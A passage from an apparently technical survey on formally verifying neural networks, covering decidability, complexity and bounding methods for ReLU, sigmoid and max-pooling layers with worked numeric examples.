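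The problem remains hard for networks with few inputs if they can be deep. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer.

The certificate exists only for unsafe networks. Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding whether every allowed input gives a safe output is coNP-complete. Checking a counterexample is quick, but a proof of safety may have to account for exponentially many cases. Verification time depends less on the size of the network than on the number of unstable neurons, since a stable ReLU is linear over the inputs in question. If twenty of a network's thousand ReLUs are unstable, verification needs at most about a million linear programs. Splitting the input set into smaller parts often makes more neurons stable.

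### Sigmoid is smooth but not polynomial

Polynomial constraints describe ReLU exactly: y = ReLU(z) holds when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. For max-pooling, y must be at least as large as every input, and the product (y − x₁)·…·(y − xₙ) must be zero. Max-pooling can also be rewritten with ReLUs, because

max{x₁, x₂} = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

so the complexity results for ReLU networks extend to it.

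No finite set of polynomial inequalities can describe the graph of the sigmoid function y = σ(x), even over a short interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof. If such a set existed, x and y would satisfy a polynomial equation on that interval. Since e^(−x) = (1 − y)/y, x and e^(−x) would satisfy one too, and that equation would extend to the whole line. This is impossible because the exponential function outgrows every power of x. A tool that stores sets as images of polynomials can therefore enclose a sigmoid layer's outputs but never match them exactly.

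Sigmoid's smoothness is also of limited help, because its Taylor series around zero converges only for |z| < π. The denominator 1 + e^(−z) is zero at the imaginary number z = iπ, and the function grows without bound near that point. Around a centre m, the series converges only within √(m² + π²) of m. Large weights reduce the range of inputs this covers. If a neuron multiplies its input by 10 before applying sigmoid, the series around the switching point converges only for inputs within 0.31 of that point. On a wider set, adding terms makes the approximation worse, which is why Xie and Alanwar use polynomials fitted to the whole interval.

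### What an algorithm can decide

Tarski proved that an algorithm can determine the truth of any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". This covers ReLU and max-pooling networks even when the constraints on their inputs and outputs are polynomial. Such constraints arise naturally, for example because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives requirements of this kind from a safety proof about the plant, and classifies the verification problem as decidable for piecewise-linear and piecewise-polynomial networks, but not for sigmoid networks. General algorithms for Tarski's problem can take doubly exponential time, so tools rely on more specialised methods.

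Sigmoid brings in the exponential function. Whether an algorithm still exists once statements may contain e^x has been an open question since the 1950s, and Bollig still lists the answer as unknown. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, link this question to neural networks. In one direction, they replace each y = σ(x) by (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, so an algorithm for Tarski's exponential problem would also verify sigmoid networks. In the other, they build a logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

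ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x),

and adding logarithms gives multiplication.

The term ln(1 + x) comes from NLReLU, a rarely used activation that computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The second direction depends on this term, so verifying networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh might be easier than Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues also report that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. For networks with smooth activations in general, they knew of no algorithm that always finishes with the right answer.

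The plant can raise the same difficulty even when every layer is a ReLU. Solutions of even simple differential equations contain exponentials, and equations for a vehicle's heading usually contain sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, note that real arithmetic with the sine function is undecidable. The zeros of sine are evenly spaced, so a formula can use them to represent the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. This argument needs an unlimited range of angles, so it does not apply to verification over a bounded set.

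### Deciding with a tolerance

For a single sigmoid network over a bounded set of inputs, the open question is whether an algorithm can always decide exact ties, where a value equals its limit. Suppose a network's error must stay below 1. An algorithm can compute the maximum error to any desired precision. If the maximum is 0.98 or 1.02, a few digits are enough to show whether the requirement holds. If it is exactly 1, the algorithm may keep computing digits forever without reaching an answer.

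Delta-decidability, which Gao and colleagues introduced, avoids the tie by accepting a small tolerance δ. The algorithm answers either that the requirement is true or that a version of it made stricter by δ is false. With δ = 0.01, the stricter version requires an error below 0.99. The algorithm must give the first answer if the true maximum error is 0.98 and the second if it is 1.02. If the maximum is at least 0.99 but below 1, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. The first answer always proves the original requirement, while the second means that the system is unsafe or has a margin of at most δ.

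Such an algorithm exists for any computable functions as long as every variable has a bounded range. Computable functions include maxima, exponentials, sines and the solutions of Lipschitz differential equations, so all the layers and the plant qualify. Computable functions are always continuous, so a mode switch has to enter the formula as separate logical cases. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes the solver dReal, which implements such an algorithm. Following the scheme in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), dReal searches for a violation of the requirement and either proves that none exists or reports that one exists once the constraints are loosened by δ.

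Allowing a tolerance makes the problem decidable but still leaves a large number of cases to check. With exponentials and sines, searching for a violation is NP-complete, as it is for exact verification of ReLU networks. With Lipschitz differential equations and any mixture of "for all" and "there exists", the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder. Bournez and colleagues show that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete even for sigmoid and tanh networks at most six neurons wide.

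### Applying the network again and again

Bournez and colleagues also study a ReLU network, four neurons wide, whose output becomes its next input. They ask whether the state ever enters a target region. With a limit of T steps, the problem is NP-complete if running time is measured against T itself, but NEXP-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in T. In the second case, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, like the loops that Schilling and Zimmermann studied. A hybrid system whose state x jumps to the network's output N(x) at fixed intervals behaves the same way, so no algorithm can decide reachability for nonlinear hybrid systems in general.

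The construction stores an unlimited amount of information in the digits of one number and multiplies by four to read the next digit. That multiplication would also enlarge a rounding error by a factor of about a million in ten steps, so no real controller could run it for long. Verification is still hard with fixed precision. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for requirements stated over bits. Bournez and colleagues believe that the time-limited problem becomes easier if the network never moves two states further apart, but they have not proved it.

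Practical tools mostly use relaxations and branch and bound instead of computing exact answers. A relaxation replaces a function with simpler constraints that contain its graph. When a relaxation is too loose to settle a problem, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones.

| Layer | Property lost | Tool affected | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Derivative at zero | Taylor expansion in the starting state, mean-value bounds | Allow every slope from 0 to 1, or split at zero |
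| ReLU | One linear formula for all inputs | Linear programming | Relaxation, then branch and bound on unstable neurons |
| Max-pooling | Derivative where the largest inputs tie | Taylor expansion in the starting state, mean-value bounds | Allow every weighted average of the tied inputs' slopes, or split at the tie |
| Max-pooling | One linear formula for all inputs | Linear programming | Discard inputs that can never be the largest, then relax or split |
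| Sigmoid, tanh | Exact description by polynomials | Tarski's decision method, exact polynomial sets | Enclosure with a proven error bound, or a delta-decision |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Convergence of the Taylor series on wide sets | Taylor expansion of the layer | Smaller sets, or polynomials fitted to the whole interval |

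## Bounding ReLU and sigmoid layers

Methods for bounding a layer's outputs differ mainly in how much of the link between a neuron's input and its output they preserve. The vehicle's network from the worked example, y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−x), is small enough to bound by hand with each method. With a = ReLU(2x) and b = ReLU(−x), the output is y = a − b.

The contract requires −2 ≤ y − 2x ≤ 2. For offsets x between −0.5 and 1, the input to a is z = 2x, which ranges over [−1, 2], and the input to b ranges over [−1, 0.5], so both neurons are unstable. The true value of y − 2x lies between 0 and 0.5 on this range. For offsets from −1 to −0.5, both neurons are stable and the network is y = x, so only the range from −0.5 to 1 needs further analysis.

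### Intervals and triangles

Interval arithmetic keeps only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. It takes little more computation than running the network, and gives [0, 2] for a, [0, 0.5] for b and [−1, 2] for 2x. These ranges put y − 2x between −2.5 and 3, which doesn't prove the contract. The value 3 would need both a = 2, which happens only at x = 1, and 2x = −1, which happens only at x = −0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores that a and 2x depend on the same x. The resulting loss of precision grows with the network's depth. Xie and Alanwar tested how well a six-layer tanh network that classifies handwritten digits tolerates changes in brightness and contrast. Interval arithmetic could not certify even a small part of the intended range for any of 60 test digits, although it computes each neuron's output range exactly from its input range.

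The triangle relaxation keeps the relation between a neuron's input and its output. For z in [−1, 2] it allows every point that satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2). Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that the triangle between this line and the graph has area −αβ/2 for an input range [α, β]. For [−1, 2], the area is 1, while the box given by interval bounds has area 6.

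With a triangle for each neuron, linear programming finds that y − 2x lies between −1/3 and 2/3, which proves the contract. The upper limit is above the true 0.5 because the triangle allows a = 2/3 at x = 0, where the ReLU returns 0. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU, so a tighter bound requires tighter input ranges, constraints that link several neurons, or splitting. This method is slow because each linear program has a variable for every neuron, and finding the input ranges of a deep layer takes two programs per neuron.

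### Linear bound propagation

CROWN avoids linear programming by keeping a single lower line, a ≥ s·z, whose slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. The upper line stays the same. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the procedure, which starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing each neuron by one of its two lines. For an upper limit, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and one with a negative coefficient its lower line. In the example this gives

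y − 2x = a − b − 2x ≤ (2/3)(2x + 1) + s·x − 2x = (s − 2/3)·x + 2/3,

where s is the slope of b's lower line. Only x is left, so the limit is the larger of the values at x = −0.5 and x = 1. With s = 0 or s = 1 it is 1. With s = 2/3 the x term vanishes and the limit is 2/3, the same as from linear programming.

A common default sets the slope s to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For a, the area is 3 − 1.5s, so the default is s = 1. For b, whose range is mostly negative, it is 0. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so a program can also search for the best one by gradient steps and stop at any time without losing soundness. This method is called α-CROWN. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, adjusts the slopes to tighten both the final limits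 and the input ranges of the hidden layers. It computes those ranges by the same procedure, treating each hidden layer in turn as the output. The work is almost entirely matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

### Zonotopes

Linear bound propagation returns limits, but reachability analysis often needs a set that it can pass on to the next layer. A zonotope is such a set. The starting offsets form the zonotope x = 0.25 + 0.75·ε₁, where ε₁ lies between −1 and 1, and the weighted sums in a layer only shift and scale it. At an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines:

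(2/3)·z ≤ a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

A slope of 2/3 makes the band as thin as possible. A band of slope λ whose lower edge passes through the kink needs a height of at least λ to reach the graph's left end and at least 2 − 2λ to reach its right end. The larger of these heights is smallest when the two are equal, at λ = 2/3. The output is then a = (2/3)·z + 1/3 + (1/3)·ε₂, where the new factor ε₂ represents the error at this neuron.

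The band has area 2, and at z = −1 it allows a = −2/3 even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. In the example, the resulting bounds on y − 2x are −0.67 and 0.83. The zonotope keeps the shared factor ε₁, so later layers and control steps still relate their values to the starting offset. Each unstable neuron adds a factor, and long computations have to merge some of these factors. Ladner and colleagues list two competing tools built on zonotopes, PyRAT and CORA, and CORA passes many zonotopes through a network at once on a graphics processor.

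### Exact treatments

Star sets can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly. A star set is a centre plus a combination of vectors, like a zonotope, except that its coefficients can be constrained by any linear inequalities. At an unstable ReLU, the method cuts the set at z = 0. It sets a to 0 in the part with negative z and to z in the other part, then continues with two star sets. It can cut each of them again at every further unstable neuron. The tools NNV and nnenum work this way, and NNV can also return the complete set of inputs that break a requirement. An inexact version that needs less computation keeps one star set and adds the three inequalities of the triangle.

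Mixed-integer programming leaves the cutting to a solver. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable k that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 2k and a ≤ z + 1 − k.

If k = 0, these constraints force a = 0, and if k = 1, they force a = z. If k may also take fractional values, eliminating it gives exactly the triangle. A solver typically starts from this relaxation and branches on k where necessary. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for the smaller networks it verifies.

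A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces as one set. Some of its factors must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations tie the factors together. In Zhang and Xu's construction, each unstable neuron adds one of these binary factors, four continuous factors and three equations. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, whereas a list of star sets can double in length with each one. Checking a property of the set, such as whether it intersects the unsafe states, is still hard because it requires solving a mixed-integer program.

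Zhang and Xu let the user cap the number of two-valued factors. They rank all unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, keep those with the largest triangles exact and relax the rest. In the vehicle's network, the triangle for a has area 1 and the triangle for b has area 0.25. A cap of one therefore keeps a exact, which lowers the upper limit on y − 2x to the true value of 0.5 and leaves the lower limit at −1/3. The ranking is only a heuristic, since a neuron with a large triangle may have little effect on the output.

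The example is a model of two carts joined by springs and dampers. Two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, imitate the plant and the controller. Together they have 12 memory units. The number of unstable neurons that the set had to account for rose from three at the second step to nine at the fifth, so an exact treatment requires more computation as the loop runs, even when the networks are tiny. The sets are also exact only for the network trained to imitate the plant, not for the plant itself.

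| Method | Limits on y − 2x | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.5 to 3 | One pass through the network |
| Zonotope | −0.67 to 0.83 | One extra factor per unstable neuron |
| CROWN, default slopes | −0.5 to 1 | A backward pass for each layer |
| CROWN, optimised slopes | −0.33 to 0.67 | Repeated backward passes |
| Triangles | −0.33 to 0.67 | Linear programs |
| Star sets, mixed-integer, hybrid zonotope | 0 to 0.5 | Up to exponential in the number of unstable neurons |

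### Splitting a ReLU at zero

Suppose a stricter contract required y − 2x ≤ 0.6. The network satisfies it, but the triangle relaxation proves only an upper bound of 0.67. Branch and bound proves the requirement by splitting a at z = 0 and bounding each case separately. For z ≥ 0, a equals 2x, so y − 2x = −b, which is at most 0. For z ≤ 0, a is 0, and the lower line of slope 1 for b gives y − 2x ≤ −x, which is at most 0.5.

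In a larger network, Shi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the requirement, stop.
2. Otherwise put the problem in a pool.
3. Take a problem from the pool, choose a neuron, and split its input range in two.
4. Compute new bounds for both halves. Discard each half that meets the requirement and return the others to the pool.
5. Repeat until the pool is empty, which proves the requirement, or time runs out.

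The bounds in step 4 should use z ≥ 0 in one half and z ≤ 0 in the other. Recomputing every neuron's range after each split would take too long, so Shi and colleagues update only the range of the neuron they split and add the new condition through a multiplier, the β in α,β-CROWN. In the half with z ≥ 0, for example, b's upper line gives y − 2x ≥ x/3 − 1/3, which is at least −0.5 over all offsets from −0.5 to 1. Since x ≥ 0 in this half, subtracting β·x for any β ≥ 0 leaves a valid lower limit, and β = 1/3 raises that limit to −1/3. Recomputing b's range would have shown that b is stable and given the exact value, 0.

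The choice of neuron matters because a poor split doubles the work for little gain. Fully testing every candidate takes too much computation, so Shi and colleagues estimate the benefit of each split. During the first pass, they store each neuron's linear bounds in terms of the network's input, then reuse them as a shortcut for scoring splits. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that link several neurons. For the vehicle's network, one such constraint is a − 2b = 2x, which holds for every x. Substituting it gives y − 2x = b, which lies between 0 and 0.5, so adding this constraint would have made splitting unnecessary.

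Once a branch has fixed every unstable ReLU, it is linear, so the search can always finish in principle. When there are only a few inputs, splitting the input range often works better. Splitting the range of offsets at x = 0 makes both a and b stable. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks.

### Tangents and chords for sigmoid

Sigmoid has no straight pieces, so the choice of bounding lines depends on which way the curve bends. It bends upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z, with an inflection point at z = 0. On [1, 3], where it bends downwards, the chord joining the curve's values at the two ends of the range lies below the curve and serves as the lower line. The tangent at any point in the range lies above the curve and can serve as the upper line. On [−3, −1] the roles are reversed.

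When a range contains zero, a tangent drawn on one side of zero can cross the curve on the other side. On [−1, 2], the tangent at a point t stays above the curve only if t is at least about 0.49, the value at which the tangent passes through the curve's left end. The tangent stays below the curve only if t is at most about −0.92, the value at which it passes through the right end. On [−0.5, 2], no point is far enough left for a tangent to stay below the curve, so the chord becomes the lower line. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) sets out these cases for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, which share the same shape. The limiting tangent points have no formula, but a few steps of numerical search find them.

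Many tangents are usually valid, so a tool has to choose one. One option is the tangent that leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve. A straight line's average height over a range equals its height at the midpoint, so this is the valid line that is lowest at the midpoint. On [−1, 2] it is the tangent at 0.5. Xiao and colleagues show that this choice is the best possible for one layer but not always for a whole network. They compared two earlier methods by the largest change to every pixel that provably leaves a digit classifier's answer the same. On a four-layer sigmoid network, the smallest-area method, VeriNet, certified 0.03594 and DeepCert certified 0.03587. On a six-layer network, VeriNet certified 0.03024 and DeepCert certified 0.03602, about a fifth more. Xiao and colleagues instead place the tangent, where it is valid, at the value the neuron takes for the unperturbed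 image, and this beat both methods in 96.67% of their tests.

α-CROWN optimises the lines to tighten the final limit instead of relying on a fixed rule. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, Shi and colleagues proved 18 of 100 images robust with CROWN's fixed lines and 65 with optimised ones.

### Splitting a curve

Splitting the input range also works for sigmoid, but the function remains nonlinear on each half, so the bounds get tighter without becoming exact. Halving the range reduces the gap between the bounding lines and the curve to roughly a quarter, which is enough to prove a requirement that holds with some margin.

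Shi and colleagues split at the point that minimises the total area between the bounding lines in the two halves, since zero is no longer the obvious choice. They compute these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and look them up during verification. The advance computation is done once per model and took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network.

The tests of GenBaB used image classifiers, allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 and gave each case 300 seconds. They excluded images that plain CROWN could already certify and those for which an attack succeeded. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, branching raised the number of proofs from 28 to 58 out of 100. Most of the gain came from better choices of which neurons to split. With splits at the midpoint, a simpler scoring rule reached 34 proofs and the new rule reached 57. Optimising the split points added one more.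 With 500 neurons per layer, branching raised the total only from 16 to 24.

Branching did not help GenBaB on a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons or on the six-layer tanh network above. It proved exactly as many cases with branching as without, although attacks found no counterexample for about 30 of the unproved cases in each network. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds so loose that splitting single neurons barely tightens them, possibly because the networks had not been trained to be robust.

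GenBaB's application closest to a physical system is a network that plans the output of electric power plants. The requirements involve sines, products and squares as well as the network's ReLUs and sigmoids. One of the 23 cases had a counterexample. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without branching and at most 21 when it split only ReLUs.

### Polynomial enclosures

Linear bounds don't capture the curvature of a sigmoid, and in a closed loop this introduces error at every control step. A polynomial can follow the curve, so the verifier replaces σ(z) on the range [m − w, m + w] with a polynomial q(z) of degree N plus an error of at most r. It carries q forward as an exact function of the starting state. Only r adds new uncertainty, so the verifier needs a polynomial that keeps r small.

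Around zero, the Taylor series of sigmoid is

σ(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − …

The range [−4, 4] in Xie and Alanwar's example is slightly too wide for sigmoid's Taylor series around 0. Sigmoid grows without bound near its poles at ±iπ, so the series converges only for |z| < π. At z = 4, the nonzero terms after the constant have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60, because the powers of 4 grow faster than the coefficients shrink. At degree 10 the error reaches 3.46, although sigmoid itself changes by less than 1 over the whole range.

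Chebyshev polynomials scaled to the range oscillate between −1 and 1 on it, so each term is at most as large as its coefficient in magnitude. On [−4, 4], the coefficients fall from 0.559 to 0.0011 by degree 9. A tool finds the coefficients by making q match sigmoid at N + 1 points, spaced more closely towards the ends of the range. The error at degree 10 is 0.00044. Bernstein polynomials, a third option, are weighted averages of the function's values and need no derivatives.

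| Degree | Taylor error | Bernstein error | Chebyshev error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Xie and Alanwar turn this difference into a theorem. Let d be the distance from the centre of the range to the nearest pole, and suppose the error must stay below a tolerance t. For large N, a Taylor polynomial can meet the tolerance only if the half-width w is at most about

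d · t^(1/N),

which approaches d as N grows but never passes it. The reason is geometric. Taylor series converge on discs, and a disc that covers a wide range also contains the poles. Chebyshev approximation needs only an ellipse around the range, which can be as flat as necessary to avoid them. If the poles lie directly above and below the centre, each extra degree divides the error by a factor of roughly

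d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This factor exceeds 1 for every w (it is about 2.06 for w = 4), so any width is possible at a high enough degree. The required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. With t = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev polynomials reach half-widths beyond π at about degree 20.

### What the choice changes in a closed loop

To isolate the effect of the choice of polynomial, Xie and Alanwar ran both kinds of polynomial through the same software with the same set representation, step size and degree, and proved an error bound for each. They checked every certified set against 200,000 random samples and found no violation. The certificates cover a discrete-time model, which advances by one step of a numerical integrator at a time. A proof about the continuous motion would need further error terms.

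On single layers of random tanh neurons, the Taylor enclosure of the output was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one for inputs of half-width 0.5, and 45.7 times as wide for inputs of half-width 6. After two to four layers the ratio settled at about 1.3.

The gain is more modest in closed loops. One test used a sigmoid controller on TORA, a standard benchmark in which a rotating mass steadies a cart on a spring. For the published set of starting states, both methods proved the requirement and their results agreed to eight digits. When Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting set, the Taylor method of degree 4 could follow all trajectories to the end up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev method up to 102 times. Raising the Taylor degree to 8 did not help. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for the Taylor method and 181 times for the Chebyshev method.

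This difference can determine whether a requirement is proved. In an oscillator whose damping changes through a steep sigmoid, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 21 of 100 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev method proved the requirement. However, the starting set was chosen to fall between the two methods' limits, and splitting the set can also help. In a related system, the Taylor method covered with two pieces what the Chebyshev method covered with one. Xie and Alanwar also report that the Chebyshev method's advantage was larger in their first comparisons and shrank once they gave the Taylor method tighter error bounds.

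The choice between the two methods hardly matters for several kinds of system. Polynomial equations need no approximation, so the results are identical. For sines and exponentials, which have no poles, the Chebyshev method can handle ranges at most twice as wide. For orbital motion, where the singularity lies on the real line, the gain was 2%. The two methods also give similar results when input ranges are narrow, which is why the published benchmarks do not show a difference. There was no difference for a ReLU controller in a closed loop, and Chebyshev polynomials did slightly worse on single ReLU layers.

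### Polynomials fit a ReLU slowly

Polynomial approximations converge much more slowly for ReLU than for sigmoid because ReLU is not smooth at zero. On [−1, 1], the best degree-N polynomial approximation to ReLU has a maximum error of about 0.14/N, which follows from Sergei Bernstein's 1914 result for |x|. Reducing the error to 0.001 therefore takes a degree of about 140, whereas splitting the interval at zero removes the error because ReLU is linear on each side.

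Bernstein polynomials do even worse. The error of a degree-N Bernstein polynomial falls as 1/N for smoother functions such as sigmoid, but only as 1/√N at a ReLU's kink. Xie and Alanwar incorrectly give the 1/N rate for all Lipschitz functions, which include ReLU. On [−1, 1], the ReLU error is 0.19 at degree 4 and 0.10 at degree 16. Low-degree polynomials can still be useful for a ReLU controller because they keep the dependence on the starting state, but raising the degree is a poor way to reduce their error.

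### Choosing a method

For ReLU, the best guide is the number of unstable neurons, which can be estimated with one pass of linear bounds. For sigmoid and tanh, it is more useful to compare the half-width w of each neuron's input range, after multiplication by the weights, with the distance to the nearest pole. This distance is √(m² + π²) for sigmoid and √(m² + π²/4) for tanh, so a tanh neuron centred at zero reaches the Taylor limit at half the width of a sigmoid neuron. The boundaries in the table are rough.

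| Activation | Situation | Try first | If the result is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No unstable neurons | Exact linear formula | Look for the looseness elsewhere in the loop |
| ReLU | A few dozen unstable neurons at most | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | Star sets or mixed-integer programming |
| ReLU | Hundreds of unstable neurons or more | Linear bounds or zonotopes on a graphics processor | Branch and bound on neurons, or on the inputs if there are few |
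| Sigmoid, tanh | w well below the pole distance | Tangents and chords, or a low-degree polynomial of either kind | Split the range |
| Sigmoid, tanh | w near or above the pole distance | Chebyshev polynomial, or optimised lines if only the final limits matter | Higher degree, or branch and bound |

A tool can try several methods in turn. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star-set analysis, then a tighter one. It uses exact star sets only when the other methods fail and the network is small enough.

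## Bounding max-pooling layers

The triangle relaxation of a ReLU lies in a plane because a ReLU has only one input. A max-pooling unit with a 2 × 2 window has four inputs, so its graph lies in five-dimensional space. According to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), researchers had not agreed on a standard relaxation for max-pooling.

Two inputs are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a lies in [0, 3], b lies in [1, 2], and y = max{a, b}. Apart from the limits on a and b themselves, the smallest convex set around the graph has four faces:

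y ≥ a, y ≥ b, y ≤ a/3 + 2 and y ≤ 2a/3 + b.

The maximum is a convex function, so a plane that lies above it at every corner of the input range lies above it throughout that range. Two inputs give four corners, but a 2 × 2 window has 16 and a 3 × 3 window has 512. The upper side of the convex set can therefore have many faces, and most tools keep only one or a few of them.

### Rewriting pooling as ReLUs

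The earlier rewriting of max-pooling with ReLUs has a shorter form if b may also enter the sum directly:

max{a, b} = b + ReLU(a − b).

Writing y = max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) lets a tool built for ReLUs analyse pooling, but gives a looser bound. Suppose a lies in [0, 3] and b in [1, 2]. Then a − b lies in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts the ReLU's output between 0 and 2 and limits y to 2 + 2 = 4. The true maximum is 3, which a tool would get directly by taking the larger of the two upper limits. With the triangle relaxation, ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a − b + 2)/2, so y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1, which is at most 3.5. This is still above 3 because the relaxation uses only the range of a − b, which contains less information than the separate ranges of a and b.

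A 2 × 2 window takes three such steps: one for each pair of inputs and one for the two winners. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses six ReLUs, because it targets a solver whose networks consist only of linear layers and ReLUs. The value b then has to pass through a ReLU as well, which gives

max{a, b} = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l,

where l is a lower limit for b. The second ReLU is always active, so at most three of the six are unstable. The numbers still add up quickly. The first pooling layer of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has 112 × 112 windows in each of 64 channels, so rewriting it takes at least 2.4 million ReLUs.

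Many networks apply ReLU just before pooling, and swapping the two operations saves some of this work. Since ReLU never decreases, the maximum of four ReLU outputs equals the ReLU of the largest input. After the swap, each window needs one ordinary ReLU instead of four, which reduces its total from seven ReLUs to four. The same swap works for sigmoid and tanh.

### Discarding inputs that cannot win

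Suppose the window also contains c in [0, 0.8] and d in [−1, 0.5]. Neither can be the largest, because b is at least 1. A tool can drop both and compare only a and b. If only one input remains, the pooling unit copies it, and no relaxation is necessary.

The tool should discard inputs that can never be the maximum before it rewrites anything. If it first computes max{c, d} as c + ReLU(d − c), interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. That is above b's lower limit, so the comparison between the two pairs looks undecided, even though neither c nor d can be the maximum.

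Comparing ranges can fail to show that one input is always larger than another. If two neighbouring values are t and t + 0.1, with t anywhere between 0 and 1, their ranges are [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1], which overlap even though the second value is always larger. A method that tracks how both values depend on t, such as a zonotope or linear bound propagation, can bound their difference and discard the first. This matters for camera images because a change in lighting often makes neighbouring pixels brighter or darker together.

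### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming gives each input xᵢ in a window a selector δᵢ, which must be 0 or 1. The selectors add up to 1, so exactly one input wins. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* combines this with the constraints

y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (u − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ) for every i,

where lᵢ is the lower limit of xᵢ and u is an upper limit for all the inputs. If δᵢ = 1, these constraints force y = xᵢ. For the other inputs, the second constraint is loose enough to have no effect.

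With fractional selectors, these constraints limit y to 3.6 for a and b, slightly looser than the triangle's 3.5. Replacing u in each constraint with the highest upper limit among the other inputs is still valid and lowers the limit to 3.5. Adding the constraint y ≤ 3 removes the remaining gap at that point. The selectors also need less branching. Three ReLUs can be active or inactive in eight combinations, but there are only four cases for which input in a window is the largest. If x₁ is the largest, the order of x₃ and x₄ does not matter.

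ImageStar extends star sets to images, so the centre and vectors of each set are images. Convolution is linear, so the method applies it to each of these images separately, and the result is exact. At a max-pooling window, linear programs can determine which pixels could be the largest. If there are several candidates, the exact method splits the set into one part for each.

In the example, a = 1.5 + 1.5α and b = 1.5 + 0.5β, with α and β between −1 and 1. The set splits into one part where 3α ≥ β and y = a, and another where 3α < β and y = b. The next window may split each part again. The number of parts depends heavily on how many coefficients the set has. The earlier scene with two lamps needs only two coefficients, so most combinations of largest inputs across the windows are impossible and produce no part. An inexact version can avoid splitting by adding y as a new coefficient that is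 at least as large as every input in the window and no larger than the highest of their upper bounds.

Hybrid zonotopes keep all the parts in one set and also represent convolutions exactly. Max-pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs, so it needs no new construction. In Zhang and Xu's encoding, a 2 × 2 window in which every comparison is undecided adds three binary factors, 12 continuous factors and nine equations. With 144 such windows, this layer alone adds up to 432 binary variables to the mixed-integer program that checks a requirement.

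### Choosing one plane above and one below

Large networks need a method that takes less computation, such as bounding each window with a single upper plane and a single lower plane. Linear bound propagation can then treat pooling like any other layer. Ti-Lin (Xiao et al., 2022) chooses the planes that minimise the volume between them and the function. MaxLin (Xiao et al., 2024) instead minimises the highest value of the upper plane.

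To find its upper plane, MaxLin takes the input xᵢ with the highest upper limit, uᵢ, and the second-highest upper limit, uⱼ. If xᵢ can never fall below uⱼ, then y = xᵢ. Otherwise the upper plane is

y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ).

The lower plane gives the bound y ≥ xₖ, where xₖ is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. All of this takes only a few comparisons per window.

For a and b, the upper plane is y ≤ a/3 + 2, whose highest value is 3. The smallest-volume rule does not single out this plane. For any r between 0 and 1, the plane

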